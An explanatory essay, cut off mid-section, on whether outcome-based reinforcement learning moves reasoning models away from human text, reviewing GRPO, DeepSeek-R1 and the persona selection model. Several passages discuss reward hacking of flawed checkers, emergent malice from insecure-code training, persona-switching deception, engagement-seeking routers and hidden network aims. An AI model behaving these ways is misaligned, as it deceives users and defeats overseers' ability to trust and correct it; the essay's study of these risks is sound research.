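# Whether Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning Pulls Reasoning Models Away from Human Text

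## Pretraining, outcome-based reinforcement learning and how drift is measured

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Its developers first train it to predict text, mostly written by people. Since 2024 they have also used outcome-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on a growing scale. In this training, the model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or logic, a program checks whether each result is right, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way usually write a long chain of thought (the text in which they work towards an answer) before they answer, and are called reasoning models.

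Pretraining favours resemblance to human text because it trains a model to predict that text, but outcome-based reinforcement learning checks only the outcome. Some researchers hold that pretraining still shapes how reasoning models behave, while others expect reinforcement learning to lead the models away from human patterns as its scale grows. The disagreement matters for whether human psychology will help predict what future AI agents do, and much of it depends on what each study compared.

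### Pretraining and the stages after it

In pretraining, a model is given the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the token a 50 per cent chance and 4.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If people follow some phrase with one word seven times in ten and with another three times in ten, the best forecast is 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not the more common word is correct.

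A model at the end of this stage is a base model. Its human text prior is made up of the probabilities it has learned and the patterns behind them, which go well beyond word frequencies. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, points out that continuing a worked multiplication takes some grasp of the algorithm. In another of its examples, a woman asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and a plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. The paper uses the term personas for the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way.

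The prior is learned mostly, but not entirely, from human text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek put no synthetic text into its base model's training data on purpose, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, a term with no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text. *OctoThinker* (2025) also includes preparation for post-training among the stage's aims. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose every stage is public. Its models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 100 billion, less than 2 per cent as many. The mid-training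 data deliberately includes "thinking traces", which are long passages of step-by-step reasoning.

A small amount of this material may have a large effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general account of the field, describes mid-training as the stage that instils checking, backtracking and splitting a problem into subgoals, which reinforcement learning later amplifies. It cites the OctoThinker experiments, where the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models and none on Llama models, and attributes the difference to the reasoning-dense mid-training that Qwen had and Llama lacked. Mid-training also makes the term "base model" ambiguous. The model that Ettinger and colleagues release as "Olmo 3 Base" has already undergone mid-training, so reinforcement learning that starts from it does not start from a pure human text prior.

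The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example outputs. The token-by-token penalty is the same as before, but the collection is much smaller and more deliberately chosen. For Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, the examples are synthetic and contain long reasoning. The model then goes through preference tuning, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning begins after that, when the model has already imitated a good deal of text that no person wrote.

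### One step of outcome-based reinforcement learning

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, built hundreds of small puzzle generators for this kind of training, and one of their puzzles makes a convenient example. The model receives a grid of numbers, four by four:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

It must find the path with the lowest total from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. That path runs down the left edge and then along the bottom, and totals 24. Always stepping to the neighbour with the lower number gives 25.

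Suppose the model writes eight answers to this one problem, each with its own chain of thought, and two of them end in 24. A short program computes the true minimum, compares, and returns 1 for each of those two and 0 for the other six. The average reward is 0.25. The next quantity is each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group. In the algorithm that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the formula is

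advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the two correct outputs more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. A cap limits how much one update can gain from changing an output's probability. Many recipes also add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the model close to a reference copy. The process then repeats with a new batch of problems.

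The size of the push depends on how rare success was:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

When all eight attempts fail, the group provides no training signal. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a critical difficulty with hard questions and mentions one variant, DAPO, that drops questions without any successful attempt. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25.

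The reward depends on little besides the final answer. If the correct answer is 24, then 25, which a sensible person might give in haste, earns the same zero as 900. A careful derivation of 24 and a lucky guess both earn 1. The advantage applies to the whole output, so a detour in a successful chain of thought becomes more probable along with the steps that mattered. Wording, style, brevity, and whether a human would reason this way do not affect the reward. He and colleagues regard this as a strength, since useful habits such as backtracking can emerge without human demonstrations to copy.

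An update that doesn't take into account whether text resembles human writing doesn't necessarily push the model away from such writing. The model generates the eight attempts itself, and at the start of training their style reflects its earlier training. The update selects among these attempts. Whether thousands of such selections add up to a departure from human patterns is an empirical question that the arithmetic of a single step can't settle.

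### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The question took its present form in January 2025, when DeepSeek published two models trained with different recipes. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It argued that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores, and that imitating people rules out "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to placing the reasoning between the prescribed tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 sampled outputs per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The responses kept getting longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as the model stopped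 to re-examine steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for the public, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, called cold-start data. To make these examples, the company took chains of thought from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had human annotators rewrite them in a natural conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked the results. After fine-tuning the model on this data, DeepSeek ran a first round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

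R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says the motive for R1's style was mainly user experience. It warns that the vivid style reflects its own engineering and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. It also concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors". R1's chain of thought seems reassuringly human partly because of the annotators' work.

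### Four things that drift can mean

A model can move away from the human text prior in four senses. Its output probabilities can change, so that it writes text to which its base model would have assigned low probability. The language of its reasoning can change, so that the chain of thought switches between languages or uses words in senses that a reader no longer recognises. Its biases and choices can change, so that it no longer errs where people err or picks what people pick. Its persona can also change, so that it no longer acts like the sort of character it learned from text, with traits and aims that a reader could describe.

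A model can drift on one of these without drifting on the others. When R1-Zero began regularly writing "wait", its output probabilities changed, but it was using an ordinary English word in its ordinary sense. The cold-start examples made R1's reasoning style more like a person's, but they did not address how the model would choose between two gambles. A model might also keep a recognisable character while its private reasoning turned into shorthand.

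A model's biases and choices can differ from people's simply because it makes fewer mistakes. A pocket calculator is more accurate than any human, but that is little evidence that it thinks in an alien way. Errors that people do not make are more informative, but they may only reflect limits of competence. Marks and colleagues interpret it this way when models with advanced mathematical ability rank 9.11 above 9.9, or when models miscount the letter R in "strawberry". Similarly, an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a character who is wrong about it too. This explanation is plausible for letter-counting, but it could be given for almost any strange error, so it should carry little weight unless an independent test of competence supports it.

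Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, offers a way to keep accuracy and human likeness apart. He gave models pairs of management decisions that differed only in a detail which ought not to matter, such as an irrelevant number or a gain described as a loss avoided. His score is

s = k × (average choice with the detail − average choice without it) ÷ (n − 1),

where n is the number of options on the scale and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction known from people. On an eleven-point scale, a shift of two points in the human direction scores +0.2 and a shift of two points the other way scores −0.2. A model at zero has outgrown the bias. A model at −0.2 is exactly as susceptible as one at +0.2 and differs from people in a stranger manner. A study that reports only "less human-like bias" puts the first and the last of these in one bin.

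Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, address the same problem by comparing 20 models with both 360 human participants and an idealised agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. On their gambles, human choices correlated with the ideal agent's at only 0.14. Two models can therefore be equally far from people even though one chooses much like the ideal agent and the other does not.

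### Three comparisons, and what each can isolate

Whatever the measure, somebody has to decide which two things to measure. Studies of reasoning models mostly use one of three comparisons.

| Comparison | Earlier training | Reinforcement learning | Thinking at the time of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off in one model | same | same | differs |
| Reasoning model against a non-reasoning sibling | often differs | may differ | differs |
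| Checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning | same | differs | can stay the same |

Switching thinking on and off is easy, and it works on commercial models whose training is secret. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses this method to test whether a chain of thought protects models from sources padded with specious numbers. In all four models tested, such numbers swayed the answers about as much as a plausible account of methodology did, with thinking enabled or disabled. This is good evidence about the effect of writing a chain of thought, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the same weights, already changed by whatever training the model had, produce the answers in both modes. If training had removed or created a bias altogether, the two modes would still show no difference.

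The switch can also fail to work as labelled. Kraishan requested thinking limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens from GPT-5.1 through an intermediary service, and got 116 to 118 tokens on average at every setting. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,188 tokens when the requested limit was zero.

When researchers cannot turn off a model's reasoning, they compare the model with one from the same family that answers directly. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) makes this comparison on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, and Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, report that R1 is considerably less safe than its non-reasoning counterpart. Kraishan, who had to use this method for two of his four model families, notes that it "confounds deliberation with weights", since the two models differ in both.

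R1 is usually compared with DeepSeek-V3, the conversational model that DeepSeek built on the same base model. This comparison is also confounded, because DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability, including patterns of verification and reflection, from an R1-series model into V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If R1 and V3 behave alike on a test, reinforcement learning may have had little effect, or V3 may have acquired its effects from the R1-series model.

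The Olmo 3 family has an even more complicated training history. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct model starts from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint. It then trains on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning removed, goes through its own preference tuning, and receives the same reinforcement learning stage as Think. Because both models have had outcome-based reinforcement learning, comparing them cannot measure the effect of adding it. Ge and colleagues conclude from paired open models that training for mathematical reasoning separates the two groups they observe, but the pairs alone cannot show whether the separation came from imitating worked reasoning or from reinforcement learning.

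A checkpoint comparison tests the same model immediately before and after one training stage. Both checkpoints share the same pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from that stage. In DeepSeek's figures, for example, accuracy on AIME rose from 59.0 per cent after the cold start to 74.0 per cent after the first round of reinforcement learning, while the score on ArenaHard, a test of which answers a judge prefers, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Comparing V3 with the finished R1 could not have shown that either change came from that round.

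The method depends on developers publishing intermediate versions of a model, and ordinary open releases contain only the final one. Ettinger and colleagues released every stage of Olmo 3, together with "RL-Zero" models trained with reinforcement learning directly from Olmo 3 Base. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses 13 of these checkpoints and also tests the Think models with their reasoning suppressed. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen the chain of thought, so it may affect behaviour partly through the extra reasoning and partly through changed weights that act even without it. Suppressing the reasoning at each checkpoint helps to separate these two effects.

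Even a clean comparison covers only one training stage, one starting model and one set of rewards. The 13 Olmo checkpoints come from small models, with 7 billion parameters, and the main reinforcement learning stage used about 105,000 prompts. That stage also included general chat, where no program can verify what is correct, so the RL-Zero models trained only on mathematics are a purer test of outcome-based rewards. Leaked test questions can also distort results. Ettinger and colleagues note that when mid-training data contain the evaluation problems, even spurious rewards can work as well as true ones, presumably because training only has to bring out answers the model has already seen. They removed such overlaps from the RL-Zero data, but outsiders cannot make the same check for models whose earlier training data remain secret.

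## The case that pretraining keeps shaping behaviour

A checkpoint comparison can show that a behaviour survived reinforcement learning, but it takes a theory to explain why it would. The fullest theory on the side of pretraining is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. ("Model" here means a theory and not a neural network.)

### Two claims about characters

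The theory claims that a language model learns to simulate many personas as it learns to predict text in pretraining. These personas are based on real people, fictional characters, and real and invented AI systems. The theory also claims that post-training, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, refines one persona, the Assistant, and that users then deal mostly with that character. Anthropic adds in its short summary that this happens without "fundamentally changing its nature".

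A base model can play a helpful assistant before any post-training. Askell and colleagues showed this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training makes the character more specific, but the network still predicts what such a character would write next. They therefore distinguish the character, which they call the Assistant, from the network that produces it. They think it is sensible to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one might discuss Hamlet's, but much riskier to attribute beliefs and goals to the network.

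Marks and colleagues credit this idea to Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist, among others. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how its emphasis has changed. Janus and Shanahan presented language models as role-players with a huge range of short-lived characters. Nostalgebraist, and later Marks and colleagues, gave more weight to the one character that post-training makes the default. This change matters because a lasting default character gives observers a basis for predicting a model's behaviour.

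The concept of a persona remains vague, and Marks and colleagues list defining it precisely as an open problem. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict their behaviour. On this account, post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the Assistant need not match anyone who wrote a document.

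The theory also allows for much new learning. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so post-training must have taught it. Marks and colleagues interpret this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. They also accept that the Assistant varies with context and that a model sometimes stops playing the character altogether. These concessions make the theory more believable but also harder to refute.

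### Why training would keep the characters

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues themselves point to networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without human games to copy. Their case depends on what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a language model instead. It has four premises:

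1. Post-training mostly elicits abilities that the base model already has.
2. The characters that a base model can simulate already supply flexible, goal-directed behaviour.
3. Post-training asks for behaviour that a human-like character could plausibly show.
4. Gradient training, which improves a network by many small adjustments to its weights, tends to reuse existing machinery.

The conclusion is that the goal-directed behaviour of a finished assistant comes largely from a persona that pretraining supplied.

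A separate argument for this conclusion is the elicitation premise, which holds that post-training mostly brings out what the base model can already do. For example, a base model has read good and bad code and can write either, but it often writes bad code because bad code is common. Post-training makes good code more likely. If most post-training works this way, most of the finished model's computation, including its personas, comes from the base model. Marks and colleagues cite experiments that support both sides and call the matter "very poorly understood".

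The remaining premises work together, and they could hold even if post-training taught the model a great deal. To predict text about people, a model has to represent how many kinds of people pursue their goals in many different circumstances. Marks and colleagues call this a kind of "meta-agency", a general ability that only needs to be given particular goals and beliefs. An assistant needs this ability to plan a task for a user, and adapting the existing one takes less change than building another.

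The premise about human-like behaviour fits ordinary assistant training well. Marks and colleagues point out that developers train assistants to converse as a helpful and knowledgeable person would, not to write strange strings that decode into the motions of pistons. The premise fits outcome-based reinforcement learning less well. In the grid puzzle described earlier, a patient human solver could have written a chain of thought ending in 24, so a persona can earn the reward, but so can any other process that reaches 24. The premise therefore shows that a human-like character is good enough for the task, and the tendency to reuse machinery has to explain why training would keep one.

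Marks and colleagues argue for that tendency with an analogy to evolution, which adapted the forelimb bones of an early vertebrate for many purposes rather than growing a second, independent kind of limb alongside them. In the analogy, the base model's personas are the ancestral limb, and post-training reshapes them.

Reinforcement learning plausibly reuses mechanisms from pretraining, because each update only selects among the model's own attempts, and a wholly new mechanism would earn no reward until it had begun to form. However, the forelimb comparison supports less than it may seem to. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same bones, yet knowing how a bat uses its wing does little to help predict what a whale does. Reuse would mean that the Assistant descends from human-like characters, but not that the resemblance is guaranteed to last through any amount of further training.

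Research on model internals gives the reuse premise some support. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content is as easy to read from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned ones. Marks and colleagues cite *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which found a direction that tracks the Assistant persona in the activations of both post-trained models and their base models. They caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features learned later, in which case the evidence would overstate how much models reuse from pretraining.

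### Fine-tuning as conditioning on evidence

A stronger version of the view treats training as a form of inference. On this account a base model implicitly assigns a probability to each kind of character that might be speaking. Every training example is evidence about which kind it is, and the update follows the rule for conditioning a probability distribution:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that such a character would write this output.

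Suppose training rewards the Assistant for slipping a security flaw into a program, and only three kinds of character are possible. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of character | Weight before | Chance of writing the flaw | Weight after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 28% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 56% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 16% |

A second example of the same kind would raise the malicious character's weight to about 40 per cent. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. It also explains why a known remedy works, which is to have the user ask for insecure code in the training example. All three characters would then supply it about equally often, so the example carries no information about the Assistant and their weights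 don't change.

The same reasoning applies to outcome-based reinforcement learning, although its reward does not depend on character. The reward can go to a correct answer reached by patient checking, as a careful solver would write, or to an answer that passes only by exploiting a flaw in the checking program, as a cheat would write. Rewarding the second kind should make the Assistant more like a cheat in general.

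The explanation depends heavily on invented numbers, so it is easier to give after an experiment than before it. If training on insecure code had produced only a sloppy assistant, a believer in the theory could have claimed success by pointing out that careless programmers greatly outnumber malicious ones. A fair test would first estimate the weights from the base model and then predict the result.

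*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different difficulty for strict conditioning. In its experiments, models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants took on traits of the characters they resembled. Strict conditioning gives little reason to expect this transfer, because such stories are not direct evidence of what sort of character the Assistant is.

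Marks and colleagues themselves reject the strict version, in which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text and only its estimate of who is speaking has changed. To test it, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide the model's next task. Heads meant an exercise about the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

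The outcome of a fair coin toss does not depend on which task the Assistant prefers, and the sentence was the user's, so post-training had changed something beyond how the network represents the Assistant. Other researchers have found internal features that exist only in post-trained models, many of them tied to refusals or to the chat format. In one study, these made up less than 1 per cent of all features.

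### Whether anything besides the Assistant has aims

If post-training does more than conditioning, it might also give the model aims that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions on this without committing to one.

The operating system view, at one end of the range, treats the network as a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant as a person inside the simulation. Like the laws of physics, the engine has no goals of its own to steer anyone towards. Post-training may add simple devices, such as a filter that blocks certain content, but every goal still belongs to a persona. On this view, someone who fully understood the Assistant's goals and values would have little reason to fear hidden goals elsewhere in the system.

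The view at the other end is called the masked shoggoth, after a many-tentacled monster from horror fiction. It holds that the network has aims of its own, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. Studying the Assistant would then reveal little about those aims, and the network might stop playing the role in circumstances far from anything in training.

The router view lies between these positions. It holds that post-training builds a mechanism that chooses which persona to enact, and that this mechanism can serve an aim that no persona has. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to maximise the time users spend with it. The network might develop several Assistant personas with different personalities and interests, continually estimate the chance that the user is getting bored, and switch personas when that chance grows large. The whole system would then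 pursue engagement, although no persona wants to keep users hooked and each may be sincerely interested in a subject such as gardening or jazz.

Deception can arise in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Switching would give users a false impression even though neither character lied, and a search for dishonesty in the Assistant's psychology would find none.

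Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude compared with the personas it selects, and its effective aim to be predictable from the training objective. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could plausibly produce such a router. A network might learn to simulate a cautious checker on some problems and a bold guesser on others, depending on which earns more reward. Each passage of its reasoning would read as if a person had written it, even though the grader's rewards had shaped when the network switched personas.

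The evidence so far does little to decide between these positions. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a data file, much as a base model would. They take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth, since one might expect a network with steady aims of its own to show them without that formatting too. The coin-flip result fits every position, because the network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into its simulation of the user.

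### Doubts about heavier training

Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation argument to weaken as post-training increases. They reason that post-training can probably teach some behaviour from scratch, so using much more of it will give models more opportunity to develop aims outside any persona and will make them less like their base models in general.

They are less sure about the tendency to reuse machinery, which might fail once training includes tasks that no adapted persona handles well, such as interpreting industrial sensors or genomic data, or directly running hundreds of scattered factories. However, each generation of AI systems leaves traces in the text that developers use to train the next, so later models may inherit and build on an increasingly detailed idea of an AI assistant. The Assistant would then stay close to its training text, but that text would have become less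 human.

A related doubt is whether the Assistant is just one simulated character among many. *Role playing vs self modelling*, an online essay, contrasts it with a simulated John F. Kennedy, who cannot telephone his wife or sign a cheque as the real Kennedy could. Any loop of action and feedback would soon expose this. An Assistant that takes itself to be an AI system does not face this contradiction. If the contrast is sound, training agents on real tasks may give the Assistant a status that no ordinary character has, and comparisons with fiction would become less informative.

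Marks and colleagues offer only an impression of how well the theory has held up. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they "have not intuitively found" that the theory became a worse predictor of how assistants behave. They report no forecasts made in advance, no score and no comparison with a rival theory. Working for a developer gives them unusual access, including to base models that outsiders never see, but it also means that much of their experience is with Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to fit a written description of a character and its values, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, so Claude may be more persona-like than a model whose post-training consisted mainly of checked answers.

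*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reasoning models do something other than simulate a persona, so the simple form of the theory should not apply to them. But it concedes that Claude kept a somewhat similar persona after outcome-based reinforcement learning. This is another impression, though it comes from a critic who had reason to expect the opposite.

### Predictions, and what would count against them

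Marks and colleagues do not discuss the four senses of drift one by one, but their premises imply something about each.

| What may drift | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Shifts towards text that the base model could already produce for some character | Successful kinds of output that nobody can draw from the base model |
| Language of reasoning | Readable text, if the chain of thought belongs to the Assistant | Private shorthand in a chain of thought that does belong to the Assistant |
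| Biases and choices | Human-like intentions, carried out as well as the model's ability allows | Stable choices unlike those of any familiar character, where ability is not at issue |
| Persona | Changes along familiar lines, such as ambition or resentment | Aims that persist whichever persona the model adopts |

A large shift in output probabilities is weak evidence by itself that reinforcement learning has pulled a model away from human text, because selecting among outputs the base model already produces can cause the same shift. Suppose one character accounts for one in a thousand of a base model's continuations and writes text that no other character would write. Restricting the model to that character produces a KL divergence of −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, from the base model, and restricting it to a rarer character produces a larger one. Better evidence is whether the base model could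 have produced the new outputs at all.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction about reasoning language is conditional. If the network treats the chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking, it should stay readable, because characters think in words that readers know. The theory predicts nothing if the network treats the chain of thought as scratch work that merely helps produce the Assistant's answer. Nobody has established which is the case, so illegible reasoning alone would not refute the theory.

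Choices are a firmer test of the view. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models selected goals differently from people, and that telling them to act as human participants had little effect. This kind of evidence can count against the view, but it does not show which stage of training caused the difference. A defender could also reply that the Assistant need only resemble some character in the training text, and that character may differ from the average participant.

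*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests testing the persona theory by measuring how much of a post-trained model's behaviour researchers can understand by querying its base model. The theory would be weakened if that share kept shrinking as the amount of reinforcement learning increased.

All of these tests depend on how freely a defender of the theory may explain away odd behaviour. Marks and colleagues attribute typical strange errors to the network's limited ability or to a character who is meant to be wrong. In their boiling-water comparison, an error would count against the theory only if it served a purpose other than portraying the character, as when an author hides a coded message in the digits.

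Marks and colleagues extend this approach to a harder case. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed that answer. The model could plainly add the numbers. They suggest that the network represented the Assistant in contradictory ways, as both knowledgeable and inclined to answer "no" to simple questions of this kind, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That may be true, but almost any incoherent behaviour could be explained this way, which protects the theory from evidence that ought to count against it.

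The theory's distinction between intention and execution suggests how to test it. The theory predicts human-like intentions but allows for clumsy execution, so it is easiest to refute with choices that take no skill, such as a choice between two tasks or between two gambles with no correct answer. An oddity would also count against the theory if it first appeared during training that made the model more capable. If the checkpoint before reinforcement learning handles a question as a person might, and the checkpoint after it is better at everything related but handles the question in a way no person would, then lack of ability cannot be the reason. A defender could still answer that training had selected a stranger character, but would then have to find that character in the base model.

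## The case that reinforcement learning leads away from human patterns

The opposing argument is that outcome-based reinforcement learning checks only the result. It therefore gives a model no incentive to keep a human way of working when another way scores as well, and it favours the other way when that scores better.

### A reward that ignores human likeness

Reinforcement learning can make a human pattern disappear. People who repair code usually make small changes. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a small conversational model faulty programs from coding competitions and rewarded each repair only for passing its tests. The model learned to rewrite the programs from scratch, even though the prompt told it to correct them instead.

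In a second version, another network learned to tell human repairs from the model's, and the reward became

reward = (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) × estimated probability that a person wrote the repair.

Accuracy then rose from 50 to 65 per cent, about the same as with training on the tests alone, and the edits were close in size to human edits. The model therefore did not need the rewrites to pass more tests. Training on the tests alone had moved it away from the human habit of small edits, which it could have kept with about the same accuracy.

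The result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. The model departed from how people repair code, which is a much smaller change than departing from human text altogether, because people also write programs from scratch. The experiment also shows that developers can reward human likeness if they have human examples to compare with.

Rewarding only outcomes allows a model's reasoning to drift from human patterns, but the drift will be steady only if strange methods score better than familiar ones. Proponents reasonably argue that they often will, because human reasoning suits human memory and human readers, and it would be a coincidence if the same habits were also best for a neural network. DeepSeek acted on a similar hypothesis when it trained R1-Zero without human demonstrations.

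The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies this reasoning to motives. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, developers first train a fictional model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and then train it heavily to complete tasks. At first the model seeks information and resources because they help it to be a better assistant. Working out that connection each time uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually weakens this step until the model pursues information and resources for their own sake. The meaning of "honest" also shifts, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie.

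Kokotajlo raised this passage in a comment on the persona selection model and asked how the two accounts differ. He thought the main difference was that reinforcement learning distorts the existing persona in his scenario, whereas in the persona selection model, training switches to a new one. When asked whose goals the model would have by then, he said the Assistant's, but he considers that label increasingly misleading because reinforcement learning is by this stage making the model quite different from a text predictor. He also denied that he was describing a shoggoth with separate aims, so his position is closer to that of Marks and colleagues than it first appears. His scenario illustrates a possible mechanism but does not provide evidence that it occurs.

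### AlphaZero and the importance of the starting point

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can work without human examples comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero started from random weights and learned by playing against themselves, using only the rules and the result of each game. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, points out that in training runs he puts at 72 hours, AlphaZero overtook ideas that chess and Go players had developed over centuries. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) concludes that building new knowledge on a massive scale through reinforcement learning is "not absurd on its face".

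The main reply is that reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a model already trained on human text. If the weights were random, the model would write random tokens, every attempt at the grid puzzle would fail, and training would have no signal. A game-playing program that starts as a beginner can still learn by playing against itself, because its opponent is just as bad and it can still win. A language model needs its training on human text to produce the first successes, and the solutions that a base model finds most easily are human-like.

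Byrnes illustrates the size of this head start with invented numbers. In the example, pretraining raises the chance of completing some task from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 per cent. Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit of selection, so pretraining contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. Those 10 bits make the model useful, but most of the search happens during pretraining.

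This account describes the start of training well, but it is less informative about the end. After each update the attempts come from the changed model, so many small rounds of selection could lead to methods that the base model would practically never produce, provided the intermediate methods also earn reward. Board games make this unusually easy, since a program can readily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. Few tasks that people want language models to do have both properties.

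Byrnes does not think language models have done anything comparable to AlphaZero. He argues that mathematicians with the background can quickly understand recent results from language models using concepts they already have, whereas a student needs years to absorb a new field. He made this judgement in July 2026, based mainly on one result about the unit distance conjecture, because he believed the developers had not released the chains of thought in the other cases he looked at.

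### The share of training spent on reinforcement learning

If starting from human text keeps a model human-like, more reinforcement learning might overcome that influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift toward reinforcement learning. OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but developers have since begun applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models.

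The trend toward more reinforcement learning is clearer than its current share of computing power. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. A later article, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning alone. That would show how much the method improved performance, but not what share of the computing power it used.

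The figures that do give a share are weak:

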